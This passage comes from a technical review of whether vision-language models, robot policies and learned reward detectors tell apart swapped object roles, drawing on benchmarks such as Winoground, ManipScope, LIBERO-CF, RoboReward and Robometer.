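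This shortcut would explain why the models that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested could match images to captions even when the words were shuffled. The models had to find the right caption among those of 1,000 or 5,000 images. Most also lost little accuracy when the researchers cut the images into pieces and shuffled the pieces.

The obvious remedy is to include the reversed caption in the training batch as an incorrect match for the image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions and similar-looking images as hard negatives, and its accuracy on the relation test in the ARO benchmark rose from 63% to 81%.

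But part of this gain came from the text shortcut. Hsieh and colleagues trained one version of CLIP with swapped captions and one without. On swapped captions made by the old rules, the first scored 94% and the second 69%. On the cleaner swapped captions, they scored 76% and 71%. The advantage shrank from 25 points to 5 once the wrong captions no longer sounded wrong, because the first model had mostly learned to recognize artificial sentences.

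### The information CLIP has but doesn't use

A model might record roles even if it had no reason to use them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this for colors in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. Each image shows two objects of different kinds, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, or a red zebra and a blue lion, and CLIP has to choose between the right caption and one with the colors swapped. On three sets of computer-generated images, CLIP's accuracy was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50, where guessing gives 0.50.

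They then looked at the image vectors and the text vectors separately. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the object's color from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. They kept CLIP frozen and tested each probe on combinations of objects and colors that were not in its training data. The probes scored 0.95 to 0.99 on image vectors and 0.99 to 1.00 on text vectors.

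Guessing among the eight possible colors gives an accuracy of about 0.12, but this baseline is too low. A probe could be right half the time using only which two colors were present, without any information about which object had which. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to record the colors in a scene without linking them to objects. On the simplest set, probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, compared with 0.96 and 1.00 for CLIP. The image result is more convincing because the gap between CLIP and the control is larger.

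So CLIP's encoders do distinguish the two scenes and the two captions, but the cosine between them doesn't use the distinction. This fits the case from the first section in which the two differences in the gap $(u_1-u_2)\cdot(v_1-v_2)$ are orthogonal. If this is the problem, turning one of them towards the other should fix it. Koishigarina and colleagues did this by multiplying every text vector by a trained matrix $A$, so that, apart from rescaling, the gap becomes

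$$\big(A(u_1-u_2)\big)\cdot(v_1-v_2) .$$

The matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with CLIP's 428 million parameters, which stayed unchanged. Accuracy on new combinations rose to between 0.94 and 0.97.

This is the best evidence for the second view, because a fault that one matrix can repair is not very deep. But the repair worked only in a narrow range of cases. Every color had appeared on every kind of object in training, though not in the same pairs as in the test. When the researchers used a dataset that withheld some combinations from training entirely, such as brown cubes, the repaired model scored 1.29%. The repair also made the model worse at naming single objects. A version trained on ordinary photographs fell from 56% to 46% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

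### Relations are harder than colors

Koishigarina and colleagues treat attributes such as color, which belong to one object, as a separate problem from relations such as "on", which connect two. They mainly study attributes, but they also ran some tests on relations, with mixed results.

On ARO's relations, the matrix raised CLIP's score from 0.63 to 0.82. But the matrix used in this test was trained on captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives, so the text shortcut could explain much of the gain. In the paper's appendix, a matrix trained without shuffled captions scored only 0.59 on the same relations. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, where the shortcut doesn't work, CLIP scored 0.62, the matrix trained without shuffled captions 0.69, and the matrix trained with them 0.74. The matrix trained with shuffled captions therefore still improved on CLIP, but by 0.12 rather than the 0.19 seen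 on ARO.

*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduced What's Up, a test that uses photographs of the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a dog on a table and a dog under it. Kamath and colleagues tried 18 models, and all did poorly. In this report's terms, What's Up tests for wrong-relation errors, because the captions keep both nouns in place and change only the preposition. Even a model that ignores word order could pass, since "on" and "under" are different words. The pictures come closer to testing role reversal, because a picture of a mug under a plate also shows a plate on a mug.

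With four captions to choose from, CLIP scored 0.31, where guessing gives 0.25. Applying the matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues had trained for colors did not change the score. A matrix they trained on half of the What's Up examples reached 0.54 on the other half. So the vectors contain some information about spatial relations, but the matrix trained for colors does not extract it.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5 to test whether a generative model could get more out of the same images. LLaVA-1.5 feeds the output of CLIP's own image encoder, kept frozen, to a language model. They counted a pair of photographs as correct only if the model picked the right caption for both, which corresponds to Winoground's text score and has the same chance level of 25%. CLIP got 1.9% of the left/right pairs correct, and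 LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. On the "on"/"under" pairs, CLIP got 23.3% and LLaVA-1.5 got 52.4%.

The image encoder therefore wasn't the main obstacle. It produces 576 vectors for the patches of an image and one for the whole image, and CLIP's cosine similarity uses only the whole-image vector. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 to use only that vector, its accuracy on "on" and "under" fell from 52.4% to 8.7%. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's data didn't help with left and right, even with hard negatives. The second view therefore needs amending for relations, because better data alone didn't remove the fault, while a model that uses the patch vectors removed much of it. This doesn't rule out embedding-based detectors, since generative models that Li and colleagues turned into encoders scoring by cosine similarity still beat CLIP.

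LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2% of the pairs that differ in left and right, but only 52.4% of the pairs that differ in what is on top, as in the cup and block example. A developer who tested it only on left and right would therefore think it had mastered spatial relations when it had not.

### Newer generative models

Winoground scores have risen a lot since 2022. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, tested LLaVA-1.5 and a much newer open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The table also includes the original results for CLIP and humans.

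| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 36.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% |
| Human raters | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

The image score (middle column) is the one that matters for training, and it has improved the most. CLIP was far better at choosing captions than at choosing pictures, while Qwen3-VL does about equally well at both. This is a serious point in favor of the second view. Still, an image score of 72.0% means that in 28% of examples the model fails to score the correct picture higher for at least one of the two captions. A policy trained with these scores as its reward would get either no push towards the right outcome for that caption or a push towards the wrong one.

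Bhattacharya also tried to make the models more sensitive to roles with scene graphs. A program parses each caption into triples of subject, relation and object, such as ⟨cup, on, block⟩. A formula then measures how far two captions $a$ and $b$ exchange their subject and object:

$$A(a,b) = \alpha\big[\sigma(s_a,s_b)-\sigma(s_a,o_b)\big] + \gamma\big[\sigma(o_a,o_b)-\sigma(o_a,s_b)\big] .$$

Here $s$ and $o$ are the subject and object of each triple, $\sigma$ is the similarity of two phrases, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The model's score for a caption goes up or down by 0.3 times the result.

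As Bhattacharya notes, this term depends only on the captions, so it cannot change which picture scores higher under a given caption, which makes it useless for a reward. In a pure swap, it cannot change which caption scores higher either. If the similarity of "cup" and "block" is $q$, and every phrase has a similarity of 1 with itself, the formula gives $(\alpha+\gamma)(q-1)$ for both "cup on block" against "block on cup" and the reverse, so the term changes both captions' scores by the same amount. CLIP and BLIP had exactly the same Winoground scores with and without the term. Bhattacharya attributes this to the models being too weak to benefit, but the algebra is enough to explain it for simple swaps.

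Qwen3-VL did better when it first picked out the triples it detected in the picture and then used only those to judge whether the caption fit. Its group score rose from 62.8% to 66.0% and its text score by 1.5 points, while its image score stayed at 72.0%. LLaVA-1.5 got worse when Bhattacharya added the triples to its prompt, with its image score falling from 36.8% to 30.8%.

Another of Bhattacharya's experiments swapped the subject and object in the captions but didn't change the pictures. For a caption like "the cup is on the block", this makes the right answer wrong, so a model that relies on roles should now fail. Qwen3-VL's group score dropped from 62.8% to 43.0%, while CLIP's dropped only from 9.0% to 7.5%. Qwen3-VL clearly relies on roles more than CLIP does. We can't tell how much more from these scores, because many paired Winoground captions differ in something other than their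 subject and object, so the swap doesn't turn one caption into the other.

### What a known pairing gives away

The highest Winoground figures come from a change in the scoring. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates models because it demands that every single comparison come out right. They propose to look for the best overall pairing of pictures and captions. With two of each, there are only two possible pairings, and a model passes if the right one has the higher total:

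$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21} .$$

This is the same as requiring the gap $G$ from the previous section to be positive. The invented detector for the cup and the block failed the group score but passes this test, because 0.90 + 0.75 is more than 0.70 + 0.85.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had a group score of 69.75%. With matching it reached 91.38%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first result above human performance. The comparison is unfair because the human figure of 85.5% is an ordinary group score and would probably rise with matching too. Matching also raises the chance level from one in six to one in two, so CLIP's improvement from 7.25% to 60.00% puts it only 10 points above chance.

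Zhu and colleagues are right that the matched score captures something the group score misses. For example, on the "on" and "under" pairs of What's Up, CLIP's group score was 3.88%, but its matched score was 78.64%. In most pairs CLIP did respond to the difference between "on" and "under", but a stronger preference for one picture or one caption outweighed that response.

A success detector can't use matching to remove such a preference. Matching works because one of the two pictures is guaranteed to fit the first caption and the other the second, so the model only has to decide which goes with which. A success detector has no such guarantee. It has the much harder task of scoring one episode against one instruction without knowing whether a better outcome exists. A robot in training may build the reversed stack fifty times in a row, and the detector should give all fifty a low score.

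The same objection applies to the second half of Zhu and colleagues' method, in which a model trains on its own most confident pairings, then repeats the process. This raised CLIP's score for "on" and "under" to 99.03% without any labels. But the pairs came from a test set with a known structure. To produce similar pairs for a robot, a developer would have to stage both outcomes, and would then already know which was which.

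For these reasons, GPT-4.1's plain group score is more informative about rewards than its matched score. Every example that passes the group test also passes the image test, so GPT-4.1's image score is at least 69.75%. Current models may well do better. The scoring needs the probabilities of a model's answers, which GPT-5 did not provide, so Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1, the newest GPT model available to them that did.

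A developer who can write down the reversed instruction could use a positive $G$ without a known pairing by scoring each scene under both instructions and taking the difference as the reward. In the invented example, when the instruction is to put the block on the cup, the correct stack gets 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 and the reversed one gets 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05. The preference for the familiar scene cancels out, and the correct stack scores higher by exactly $G$, which is 0.10. The difference alone gives the robot little reason to build a stack at all, so it could only supplement the original score. It also doesn't help with pairs in which $G$ is zero or negative, which still made up about 9% of Winoground for GPT-4.1.

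## The view that the policy, not the detector, ignores the words

Even if a detector handled roles perfectly and always scored the reversed stack near zero, a robot that looks at the table and always puts the cup on the block would fail whenever someone asked for the block on the cup. Its average success would still be at most one half. On the third view, many robot policies are roughly in this position. They choose their actions based on the scene, so a better detector would only record their failures more accurately.

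Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which are policies built on a pretrained vision-language model. They typically learn by imitation, which means they are trained to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, given the camera images and the instruction.

### One scene, several instructions

In the most direct test, *ManipScope*, Li and colleagues ran the policy from the same starting scene under several instructions. For example, one scene had three blocks, and the instructions were to pick up the red, green or blue one. The first candidate object the policy moved at least 5 cm counted as its choice, and the policy passed a scene only if it chose correctly under every instruction.

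With $k$ candidates, a chooser that ignores the instruction and picks at random passes with probability $(1/k)^k$. That is 25% for two candidates, 3.7% for three and 0.4% for four, which gives the average of 16% mentioned earlier. The ten policies passed only 3.9%, worse than chance, because they often moved the same object under every instruction. They did so in 68% of the starting scenes, compared with 33% for the random chooser. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6, which controlled the same simulated robot by issuing commands, passed 44 of 50, or 88%. So the requests were clear enough, and the camera images contained the information needed to carry them out.

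Li and colleagues found the same pattern in scenes from the policies' own training tasks, so the novelty of the earlier scenes does not fully explain the failures. When asked for the blue block in these familiar scenes, five of six policies never moved it first in 100 runs and moved the red block first in 99. The policies also had the skills, since nine of the ten succeeded in at least 70% of their attempts on at least nine of ten related training tasks.

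The favorites seem to come from the demonstrations. In one training task, the robot arranges three blocks by size, and the demonstrations always start with the smallest. Li and colleagues predicted, before they had any results for this task, that policies would move the smallest block first whatever the instruction. When the instruction asked for the largest block, eight policies moved it first in 1 of 160 runs and moved the smallest first in 145. In 112 of the 160 runs, they went on to arrange all three blocks by size, as in training.

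An ordinary success rate can fail to show this. The policies succeeded 77.0% of the time in a scene where the instruction always called for the smaller of two blocks, which they preferred anyway, but 1.2% of the time in one where it called for the block on the plate, which they did not prefer.

"Ignores the words" is slightly too strong, because in nine of twelve policies, changing the color word altered the robot's first movement at least about three times as much as rerunning the same instruction did. But only LingBot-VA moved fully towards the named color. It also chose the right block under all three instructions in all ten starting scenes of the three-color test, and π0.5 did so in six. Both were reportedly trained on the same demonstrations as seven of the other policies, so the demonstrations can't be the whole explanation for poor instruction following.

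All ten types of scene test for wrong-object failures, not role reversal. The two failures are similar when only a cup and a block are on the table, because which object the robot lifts practically decides which stack it builds. However, "pick up the blue block" names only one of the candidate objects, so a policy could pass by reaching for whichever candidate the sentence mentions. That rule doesn't determine which object to lift when the sentence mentions both the cup and the block.

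Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found similar failures in LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark. Their version, LIBERO-CF, keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns 50 new tasks that are feasible in them. The tasks fall into four groups, which require an object that was only part of the background in training, a different target, several steps, or an object the policy has never seen. The table gives averages over the four groups for three policies trained on the original tasks.

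| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues also removed the object the robot had handled in training. With the instructions unchanged, average success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The old object had evidently been distracting the robot from tasks it could do. But 60% of runs still failed without it, so something else must also cause failures.

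### Why the scene wins

Robot laboratories usually collect demonstrations by setting up a scene and repeating one task in it. When a cabinet appears in training, the task is nearly always to open it, so a policy can do well without using the instruction.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with instructions and another with camera images alone, then tested both on 24 household tasks in the RoboCasa simulator. The policy with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the one without them 44.6%. This result is better evidence about the benchmark than about the first policy, which may have read its instructions correctly without gaining much from them. Fang and colleagues tested reliance on instructions more directly by removing them from policies that had trained with them. On the original LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, π0.5's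 from 96.9% to 51.7%, and π0's from 94.2% to 18.5%. The policies therefore vary a lot in how much they rely on words.

Lian and colleagues explain the shortcut with an inequality from information theory. Write $l$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action and $v$ for the image. Then

$$I(l;a\mid v) = H(l\mid v) - H(l\mid a,v) \le H(l\mid v) .$$

The left side is the information that instruction and action share beyond what the image already provides. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If every training scene with a cup and a block comes with "put the cup on the block", no uncertainty remains, and the instruction adds no information about what to do. If that instruction and its reverse are equally common, the limit is 1 bit. With a 95% to 5% split, the limit is only 0.29 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction and always attempts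 the more common stack is right in 95% of cases.

The same explanation predicts that policies will use the instruction when the scene alone doesn't identify the task, and results from LIBERO-Goal, one part of LIBERO, support this. Several tasks there, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, share the same arrangement of objects. Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, and the ordinary policy succeeded 97.4%. Policies trained by imitation ignore words that were redundant in training, but these results are strong evidence against the claim that they ignore words in general.

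### Exchanging the two objects

Very few benchmarks swap the object to be moved with the object it goes on. *InstructMove* (2026) fills its scenes with similar objects so that a robot needs the words to find the right one, so it also tests for wrong-object failures. *CogACT2* (2026) introduces RoboTwin-Instr, a benchmark that repeats scenes with identical starting images. In its spatial tasks, the robot must put a target to the left of, to the right of or on top of a reference object, which tests for wrong-relation failures.

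Two other studies come closer with stacking tasks. Lian and colleagues tested "stack green cube on yellow cube", but not the reverse. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that when the command was to put a blue cube on a red one, the success rate for just picking up the blue cube fell to around 35%. This test also covered only one direction, so the drop could come from confusion about roles or from the general difficulty of a two-step command.

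Of eight test sets, including ManipScope and LIBERO-CF, only two appear to contain a true role reversal, judging by their makers' task descriptions. One of these reversals is the task "Stack Blocks Two Inverse", used in both *NoTVLA* (2025) and *GAE* (2025), in which the robot has to stack two blocks in the opposite order from the one it has already seen. The task tests whether the robot follows the instruction instead of a trained habit, but it doesn't compare both instructions from the same starting state.

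The other is a scene with two bowls in RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks by Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026). In their study of wording, Abbas and colleagues ran three policies in this scene with the instructions "Stack the left bowl on the right bowl" and "Stack the right bowl on the left bowl", using the same eight starting positions for both. Each cell below gives the number of runs, out of eight, in which the policy made the requested stack at some point, followed by the number in which the stack was still standing at the end.

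| Policy | Left bowl on right | Right bowl on left |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 0, then 0 | 1, then 1 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 0, then 0 | 2, then 1 |
| FLUX 3 Action | 7, then 6 | 6, then 0 |

The two Cosmos policies, from NVIDIA, rarely built either stack, so their results are little evidence of whether they respond to roles. FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, built the requested stack in seven runs under one instruction and six under the other, so it must have built both stacks, each on request, from at least five of the eight starting positions. A policy that behaved the same way under both instructions could have done this only by building one stack and then the other within a single 20-second run, which seems unlikely. So at least one current policy does respond to swapped roles, though the sample is tiny and the two bowls are told apart only by their positions. A developer who checked only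 the end of each run would have seen six successes under one instruction and none under the other, and might have concluded that FLUX could build only one of the two stacks.

Most of Abbas and colleagues' 864 runs tested whether a policy does the same thing when the same goal is worded differently. For example, one instruction asked the robot to move a mustard bottle so that the bottle was to the right of a raisin box, and another asked it to move the bottle so that the box was to the left of the bottle. Across all goals, policies reached the requested arrangement 12.2 percentage points more often when the description started with the object to be moved. For the mustard bottle, 20 of 24 runs succeeded with the first wording and 2 of 24 with the second.

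Part of this looks like confusion about roles in the text itself. Abbas and colleagues tested the policies' language models on their own, without asking for any actions. FLUX's language model correctly interpreted all ten instructions that started with the object to be moved, but only four of the ten that started with the reference object. In all six errors, it swapped the roles of the two objects. For example, it took "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle" to mean that the mustard should end up on the left.

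Cosmos3 Nano fits the third view better. Its language model interpreted all twenty instructions correctly from the text alone, but the robot put the mustard in the right place in all eight runs under the first wording and in none of eight under the second. Interpreting the sentence correctly evidently wasn't enough, although the language model did make some errors when camera images were added.

These success rates don't show which object the robot moved, as the earlier example of the bowl pulled in front of the cube showed. Abbas and colleagues used an automatic rule to check this for one stretch of about two seconds in each run. The rule detected the robot moving a wrong object by at least 2 cm in 14 of the 864 stretches. Since a run lasted 20 to 40 seconds, the share of whole runs with such an error could be much higher. Because success rates can miss these errors, Yang and colleagues'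 benchmark records wrong grasps as separate events. In one of their examples, a run counts as a success although the robot also put an orange in the bin without being asked to.

### Getting a policy to read

If redundant instructions are the cause, the remedy is to train the policy on the same scene with different instructions and different actions. A few such demonstrations may be enough. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of a main task in each scene and up to two demonstrations of each alternative task. The policy put a cup in a basket in 0 of 10 attempts with no demonstration of that task, 2 of 10 with one, and 8 of 10 with two. Choosing the left of three identical cups was harder, and two demonstrations raised success only from 0 to 4 of 10.

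*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) produces such examples without new demonstrations. Given a moment from a recorded run, a vision-language model proposes a different instruction that the robot could have followed from there. If the robot was putting corn in a pot and a plate is also in view, the new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate". A simpler policy that can follow short commands then supplies the actions. The method made 500,000 new instruction-action pairs from 60,000 recorded runs. On six real tasks with distracting objects on the table, a policy trained with the new pairs succeeded about twice as often as one trained without them.

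The method doesn't need perfect labels. In a similar dataset for robots that drive around buildings, human judges found only about 70% of the new instructions accurate. To cover role reversal, the vision-language model would have to propose instructions such as "put the block on the cup", and the simpler policy would have to be able to carry them out. Glossop and colleagues tested the choice of objects and destinations but not swapped roles.

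Fang and colleagues' own remedy works while the robot is running. At each step, it computes the action $a_l$ that the policy would take with the instruction and the action $a_0$ that a policy would take from the images alone. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$a' = a_0 + \omega\,(a_l - a_0) .$$

With $\omega = 1.5$ and a separately trained policy for $a_0$, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. The share of runs in which it completed the old training task instead fell from 60.9% to 36.2%.

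The formula also shows what this can do for swapped roles. For two instructions in the same scene, $a_0$ is the same and cancels, so

$$a'_1 - a'_2 = \omega\,(a_{l_1} - a_{l_2}) .$$

If a policy already reaches slightly more towards the block when the instruction is to put the block on the cup, the method makes that difference 1.5 times as large. If the policy does exactly the same thing under both instructions, there is no difference to enlarge.

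Li and colleagues had a vision-language agent pick the target and a policy called DM0.5 carry out the movement. In three types of scene where DM0.5 alone had never followed every instruction, the pair did so from 7, 6 and 3 of 10 starting positions. This suggests that much of the failure comes from choosing the wrong object. But as Li and colleagues point out, a wrong choice could mean either that the policy disregarded the instruction or that it failed to recognize the objects.

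### What imitation leaves open

These policies learned mostly by imitation, so their failures are limited evidence about rewards. Imitation doesn't score the policy's own actions, so a policy that reaches for the red block when the instruction names the blue one loses no reward. If the demonstrations always began with the red block, nothing in training would discourage the habit. Reinforcement learning with a good detector could discourage it, as long as the training includes instructions naming each block.

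A short calculation shows how the detector and the training mix interact. Suppose a share $q$ of training runs, at least half, asks for the cup on the block, and the rest ask for the reverse. Let $m$ be the score of the right stack minus the score of the reversed one, the same for both instructions. A policy that reads the instruction and can build both stacks always earns the higher score. One that always puts the cup on the block earns it only in a share $q$ of runs. Reading the instruction is therefore worth, on average,

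$$(1-q)\,m$$

per run. With an even mix and a margin of 0.8, that is 0.4. With a split of 95% to 5%, it falls to 0.04. It is zero if the scene always comes with the same instruction, however good the detector is, and it is also zero if the detector ignores roles, however varied the instructions are. The third view and the first view each describe one way for this product to vanish, and fixing only one of them may achieve nothing.

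ManipScope and LIBERO-CF still matter for the first view because they describe the policies from which reinforcement learning would often start. Most of the policies tested did not reliably distinguish even between instructions that named different objects, so developers can't count on the initial policy to distinguish roles when the reward doesn't. Experiments that start from the same policy and change only the reward could test whether a better reward would teach such a policy to follow the wording of its instructions.

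## Whether robot success detectors read which object plays which part

Such an experiment needs at least one reward that scores the two stacks differently. The caption tests suggest that the newest general models could provide one, but those tests used photographs and descriptions rather than robot recordings paired with instructions.

Early success detectors rarely had to tell which object played which part. Rocamonde and colleagues hoped that larger models would overcome CLIP's limitations, but they based this hope on experiments in which a humanoid arranged only its own body, so there were no roles to swap. Du and colleagues asked more relational questions, such as whether the agent had placed a cactus left of a sofa. The objects in that question can naturally be swapped, but an average over ordinary questions doesn't show how a detector would answer the swapped version.

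LIV, a 2023 embedding-based model for robots, scores how well a camera image matches a sentence. Luo and colleagues applied it to a task where a robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a blue cube stands nearby. In one comparison, a policy that stacked the red cube in 20 of 64 runs and the blue one in 21 got an average score of −0.170, higher than the −0.178 for a policy that stacked the red cube in 63 of 64 runs. The worse policy also scored higher in the other three comparisons. These comparisons tested whether LIV detects a wrong object rather than a wrong role, and the two colors were easy to tell apart.

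Researchers have since trained generative detectors specifically to score robots. What these detectors learn about roles depends largely on the failures in their training data.

### Failures made by changing the instruction

Most robot recordings show successes, because people make them to teach robots by demonstration. *RoboReward* turns these successes into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot succeeds at that task but fails completely at "clean the pot on the stove". It partly succeeds at putting the pepper on a shelf, because it picks up the pepper.

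Two language models do the relabeling. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini first describes the video and plans commands that the robot's actions would satisfy to different degrees, from grade 1 to grade 4. Qwen3, a small open model, writes out the commands one at a time. GPT-5 mini then checks each command and its grade against the video and rejects those that don't fit. The developers also cut successful videos short, so that a recording might end with the cup still in the gripper. The relabeled videos, the shortened videos and attempts that human evaluators had graded gave them 45,072 training examples. They used these to fine-tune versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

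Training on these artificial failures, made by changing instructions and shortening videos, reduced the smaller model's average grading error from 1.450 to 0.845 points on the five-point scale in the developers' own test.

The prompts contain no request to exchange the objects' roles when changing an instruction. Suppose the video shows a robot putting the cup on the block, and the swapped command is "put the block on the cup". For grades 3 and 4, the planning prompt requires the same main object as in the original instruction, which rules out the swapped command because its main object is the block. For grade 1, the prompt suggests tasks whose object the robot never handled, and a swapped command could perhaps pass as one of these.

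A swapped command would then have to pass the check, and the checking prompt is inconsistent about such cases. It lists handling the wrong object as an example of grade 1, but later lists a wrong object identity as an example of a central mistake that deserves a 3. Another rule requires the checker to reject any example whose instruction names a different main object from the one in the video. If GPT-5 mini followed that rule strictly, it removed any swapped commands the planner had produced, along with many ordinary wrong-object examples. If some survived, their grade matters, because in the earlier calculation a 3 for the reversed stack barely made the right stack the more common one.

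The developers' test can't reveal this gap in the training data, because most of its examples of failure come from the same procedure. Human annotators checked each of its 2,831 examples and discarded those with unjustified grades, but this could not add a kind of failure that the procedure rarely produces. RoboReward-8B had the lowest error of 22 models on this test, at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The original Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scored 0.892. Fine-tuning therefore lowered the error, but these results don't show whether the model got better at distinguishing roles.

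Swapping the nouns in an instruction would produce a useful hard negative only when both outcomes are possible, as with the cup and the block. Swapping them in every instruction would be a poor fix, because a model can reject some of the results, such as putting a pot in a pepper, without watching the video.

### Failures made by comparing recordings

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to failures. Its reward model, Robometer, is also built on Qwen3-VL. It takes eight frames of a recording and estimates, after each frame, how far the task has progressed and how likely it is that the robot has succeeded. During training it is also given a second recording and must pick the one that fits the instruction better. This comparison doesn't require a grade for either recording, so the researchers could use failed attempts that nobody had scored. Their collection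 contains more than a million recordings.

Some of the training pairs show a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction. In others, the researchers play part of a successful recording backwards, so that the cup leaves the block again. To tie the scores to the words, they also pair recordings with different instructions. They give Robometer one of the two instructions and train it to prefer the matching recording and assign zero progress to the other.

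These mismatched pairs allow the same shortcut as CLIP's training. The stated rule requires only that the two instructions differ, and the recordings come from the whole collection, so Robometer can usually pick the right recording using the objects alone.

A small part of the collection is more demanding. The researchers included one dataset because many of its scenes contain several candidate objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray where the robot could place a cube. This dataset has 2,254 recordings (about 0.2% of the total) and trains detectors to identify the right object, but not to tell which role each object plays. The collection also includes RoboReward's training examples, with any swapped instructions that passed the check.

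Liang and colleagues tested whether Robometer matches videos with the right instructions by scoring every video under every instruction for a random sample of tasks absent from its training data. Robometer's scores were more concentrated on the matching pairs than those of the other models tested. A role-swap test is the smallest version of this grid, with two videos and two instructions. But the tasks they sampled from included folding a towel and unzipping a pencil case, which a model can easily tell apart by the objects.

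In another test, Liang and colleagues used Robometer to detect failures in 100 recordings from a real robot arm. Its average F1 score was 0.81, against 0.74 for RoboReward-4B. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Half of the failures were irreversible accidents, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot made too little progress. Neither half was designed to test whether a robot had handled the wrong object, let alone whether it had reversed two roles.

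### One set of videos, four instructions

Luo and colleagues tested Robometer more directly by changing only the instruction. They took 3,584 recorded runs in which a simulated robot was supposed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and scored the same frames under four instructions. The robot opened the middle drawer in some runs, the top drawer in others, and neither in the rest. The table shows the average probability of success that Robometer gave for the first two groups.

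| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the top drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

In the last row, Robometer's scores fell almost to zero when the instruction mentioned a cup, which shows that it doesn't simply reward any purposeful movement. But a bag-of-concepts scorer would also pass this test, because the robot was opening a drawer and not picking anything up.

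The top two rows form the equivalent of a role-swap test for wrong objects. When the instruction named the middle drawer, the runs that opened it scored slightly higher, as they should. When it named the top drawer, the order should have reversed, but the middle-drawer runs pulled further ahead. The role-swap gap $G$ is

$$0.679 + 0.602 - 0.747 - 0.619 = -0.085 .$$

On these averages, Robometer did slightly worse than a detector that ignored the drawer's name, which would have a gap of zero. A negative $G$ also rules out the earlier idea of using the difference between the two instructions' scores as a reward. When Luo and colleagues tried this on the drawers, a randomly chosen run that opened the correct drawer scored higher than a randomly chosen run that opened the wrong one only 19% of the time.

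Part of this result might be excusable because the top drawer was already partly open at the start. The final frames of a middle-drawer run therefore also show a top drawer that isn't closed, which a lenient judge might accept as "open". But this doesn't explain why the middle-drawer runs scored highest of all when the instruction named the bottom drawer.

RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. For the instruction "open the top drawer", it gave runs that opened the middle drawer an average grade of 4.91 and runs that opened the top one 4.83. Both are close to a perfect 5, so the main problem is that it accepted nearly every run in which a drawer opened.

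The problem also occurs in videos of a real robot. Luo and colleagues also ran their initial policy on one 120 times and scored the videos with Robometer. The 13 successes averaged 0.34, while the 10 runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.59. The groups are small, but the remaining runs averaged only 0.01, so Robometer clearly gave credit for opening the wrong drawer.

### How a good average hides the error

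Robometer looks far better when judged on all failures together than on wrong-object failures alone. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 means guessing. For the initial policy in the simulated drawer task, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 with all failures included and 0.539 with only wrong-object failures.

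Luo and colleagues show that the overall figure is a weighted average. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}} .$$

Here $\lambda$ was about 0.17. The other 83% of failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little, were easy to spot, with an AUROC of about 0.91.

The same formula applies to role reversal. Suppose reversed stacks make up 5% of the failures in a test set. A detector that can't distinguish reversed stacks from correct ones, but has an AUROC of 0.95 on the other failures, gets 0.9275 overall. A second detector that handles reversed stacks as well as the other failures gets 0.95. A developer comparing the two would hardly notice the difference, although only the second could be used to train a robot to put the right object on top.

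### Objects that are easy to tell apart

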